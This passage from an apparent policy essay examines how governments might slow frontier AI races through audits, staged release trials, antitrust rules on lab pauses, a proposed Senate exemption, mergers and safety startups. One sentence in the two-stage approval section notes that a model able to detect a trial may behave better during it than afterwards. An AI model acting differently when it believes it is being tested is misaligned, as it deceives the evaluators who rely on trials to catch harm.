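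Voluntary audits may come sooner. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies that signed the White House accord agreed on December 3 to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January 2027. A company that hires its own auditor can replace one that reports too many problems, so these audits will be more convincing if the auditors can publish their findings.

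### Approval in two stages

A regulator could also tax each release according to its likely harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles show why a simple tax fails when the regulator doesn't know how dangerous developers think their systems are.

Suppose two developers would each earn $50 million from releasing a system that might do $500 million of harm to other people. One developer privately puts the chance of harm at 1% and the other at 20%, so the expected harm is $5 million for the first and $100 million for the second. Taxes of those amounts would stop only the second release. But if the regulator asks for their estimates, both developers will say 1%, and it will have to charge them the same tax. That tax would stop both releases if it were above $50 million and neither if it were below.

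Two-stage approval avoids this problem by starting with a restricted trial. If the trial covers 2% of the intended users and reliably reveals the harm, a dangerous system does $10 million of harm instead of $500 million. Releasing the riskier system to everyone would cost society $50 million on average, whereas running the trial first is worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 10 = $38 million, before the cost of the delay. The developer also gains little by hiding what it knows, because the trial exposes the danger before most sales.

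This depends on the trial being realistic. A small trial can miss harms that appear only with mass use, and a model that can detect the trial may behave better during it than afterwards.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Frontier companies could also agree among themselves to slow down, so that none of them feared losing customers to the others. But US antitrust law may prohibit this.

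Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But they condemn a few kinds whatever the justification, including agreements to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) points out that an agreement to stop developing and releasing products looks like one of these.

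Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence from an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, which is essentially the argument that competition causes a race to the bottom. The court's reason was that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently, since a disaster would mostly harm people who never bought the product.

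The legal risk also depends on how the companies arrange the pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In each, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and the other developers pause work on similar models until adequate safeguards are in place.

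| Version | Why companies pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | They have promised each other | High, because a court may condemn it outright |
| Shared auditor | Each has promised the same auditor | Uncertain, because one company's failed test still stops its rivals |
| Legal requirement | The law orders them to | None |

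Monitoring and penalties help make a pause work, but a contract that provides for them is also good evidence of an agreement between competitors, which makes the pause easier to challenge in court.

The threat of an antitrust lawsuit could be enough to make pacing unattractive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, with a yearly hazard of 3%, pacing is worth only 1.4 years' profit more than racing, so a higher expected legal cost would cancel the advantage. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. If customers lost an amount equal to five years of the firm's profit, a 10% chance of losing the case would create an expected cost of 1.5 years' profit.

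On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four subscribers to AI services filed such a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they claim that the companies reached an illegal agreement when Amodei's rivals endorsed the essay, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. They trace the alleged coordination to a joint statement in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. As The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes, the plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous but say that this doesn't entitle competitors to restrict competition.

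Public endorsements seem weak evidence of an agreement, especially since Musk said in his endorsement that research was unlikely to slow. Private talks could matter more. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs will presumably want to know whether those talks covered release dates.

### Partial protections and a proposed exemption

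Existing law protects some cooperation on safety. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge joint research and testing by the rule of reason, and limits damages to actual losses for companies that notify the government. The act would probably cover companies that develop safety tests together. Felstead thinks it may not cover an agreement to pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products.

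A 2015 law lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks, but it does not clearly cover other dangers, such as a model's ability to help design a biological weapon. The law expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

Official advice is patchy. The antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and *The "Safety" Cartel* notes that they closed a consultation on new ones in May 2026 without issuing a replacement. Companies can still ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the department relaunched this service in July and withdrew a 1987 letter in August. Even a favourable letter doesn't stop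 customers or state governments from suing.

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill on July 23, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). The sponsors' summary, the Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), argues that companies sharing information about AI threats deserve the protection the law already gives those sharing information about cyber threats.

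The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt agreements to delay the development or release of AI, as well as the information sharing that news reports usually describe. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before they began, but they wouldn't need its approval. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce certain serious risks, such as weapons development or loss of control over AI. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a pause that was likely to increase those risks overall, perhaps by letting a less careful developer catch up.

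The bill sets no maximum length for a pause. It also keeps the companies' notices secret, so customers and smaller rivals might not know that a pause was under way. Its explicit ban on price fixing and dividing up markets applies only to the part about sharing information. The requirement that companies act almost entirely for safety should rule out most abuses, but it could also rule out honest agreements, since a pause that reduces danger may also save the companies money.

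The exemption is not yet law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a version of it in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. A Bloomberg report from the same month, relayed by Asianet Newsable, said the bill included the exemption. By early November, the Senate had not begun debating its version of the bill.

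### Do AI companies need an exemption?

Most of the antitrust officials quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* don't think AI companies need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, invited AI companies to bring him their concerns. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate cooperation on safety is already legal.

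Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as a pretext for standards that limit competition. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar worries among lawmakers and smaller technology companies.

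By contrast, Schnabel and Crane (2026) argue in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that the bill would keep legal uncertainty from deterring legitimate cooperation. The companies also disagree. Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI says its current talks don't need one.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of cooperation as one. Companies that warn each other about a vulnerability are probably safe under current law, and guidance could reassure them. An agreement on how fast to advance is much riskier, and guidance can't protect the companies from private lawsuits. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that a court would view companies more favorably if they invested in safety research together but set their own development schedules. Under that arrangement, companies would still face most of the pressure to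 race.

A law ordering every frontier company to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. It would also bind companies that refused to join an agreement. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. An American law also would not bind developers in China.

### Fewer companies

A government that wanted a slower race could also let the leading companies merge. In Gan's model, going from three companies to two cuts the chance of disaster by about 29%. A larger company can also pay more in damages, which eases the bankruptcy problem.

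Customers would pay more if there were fewer firms. In a standard textbook model, where identical firms choose how much to sell and demand falls steadily as the price rises, going from three firms to two raises the profit on each sale by a third and reduces the benefit to buyers by about 21%. A fault in one company's model would also affect more of the economy, and a government might hesitate to shut down a company that half the country's businesses relied on.

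Whether a merger's reduction in risk is worth higher prices depends mostly on the size of the risk. If a race between three companies carried a 1% chance of disaster and a merger reduced it in the same proportion as in Gan's model, the chance would fall by only 0.3 percentage points. Some people would still accept higher prices for that, given how much harm a disaster could do. But a speed limit for all three companies could reduce the risk while preserving price competition, and a government can relax a speed limit much more easily than it can break up a company.

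Safety rules can also reduce competition without a merger. *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that companies that help set a shared safety threshold gain influence over when their rivals can release a model. Independent evaluators would be a better choice, though they would need to know roughly as much as the companies do.

### Selling safety

Startups that sell safety products can lower the price of safeguards. The repair startup refused to pay $5 a case for a human check that saved it only $4 in compensation. If another company offered an equally good check for $3, the startup would buy it without any change in the law, and tenants would avoid most of the harm. Governments can also more easily require a safeguard that companies can already buy.

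Supporters of such startups add that paying customers quickly show whether a product is useful, whereas grant-funded researchers can spend years on a problem that nobody has. But customers mostly pay to protect themselves against their own losses. A business will buy a tool that stops attackers from hijacking its email agent, but it may not buy safeguards against biological weapons, however cheap, unless the law requires them.

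A safety product can also speed up AI adoption. If a monitoring tool removes the errors that kept customers away, companies will use AI for more tasks, including some where the remaining errors do more damage. A safety startup that depends on investors may also shift towards whatever grows fastest. Anthropic, founded by people worried about AI safety, now builds some of the most capable models, though it is only one example.
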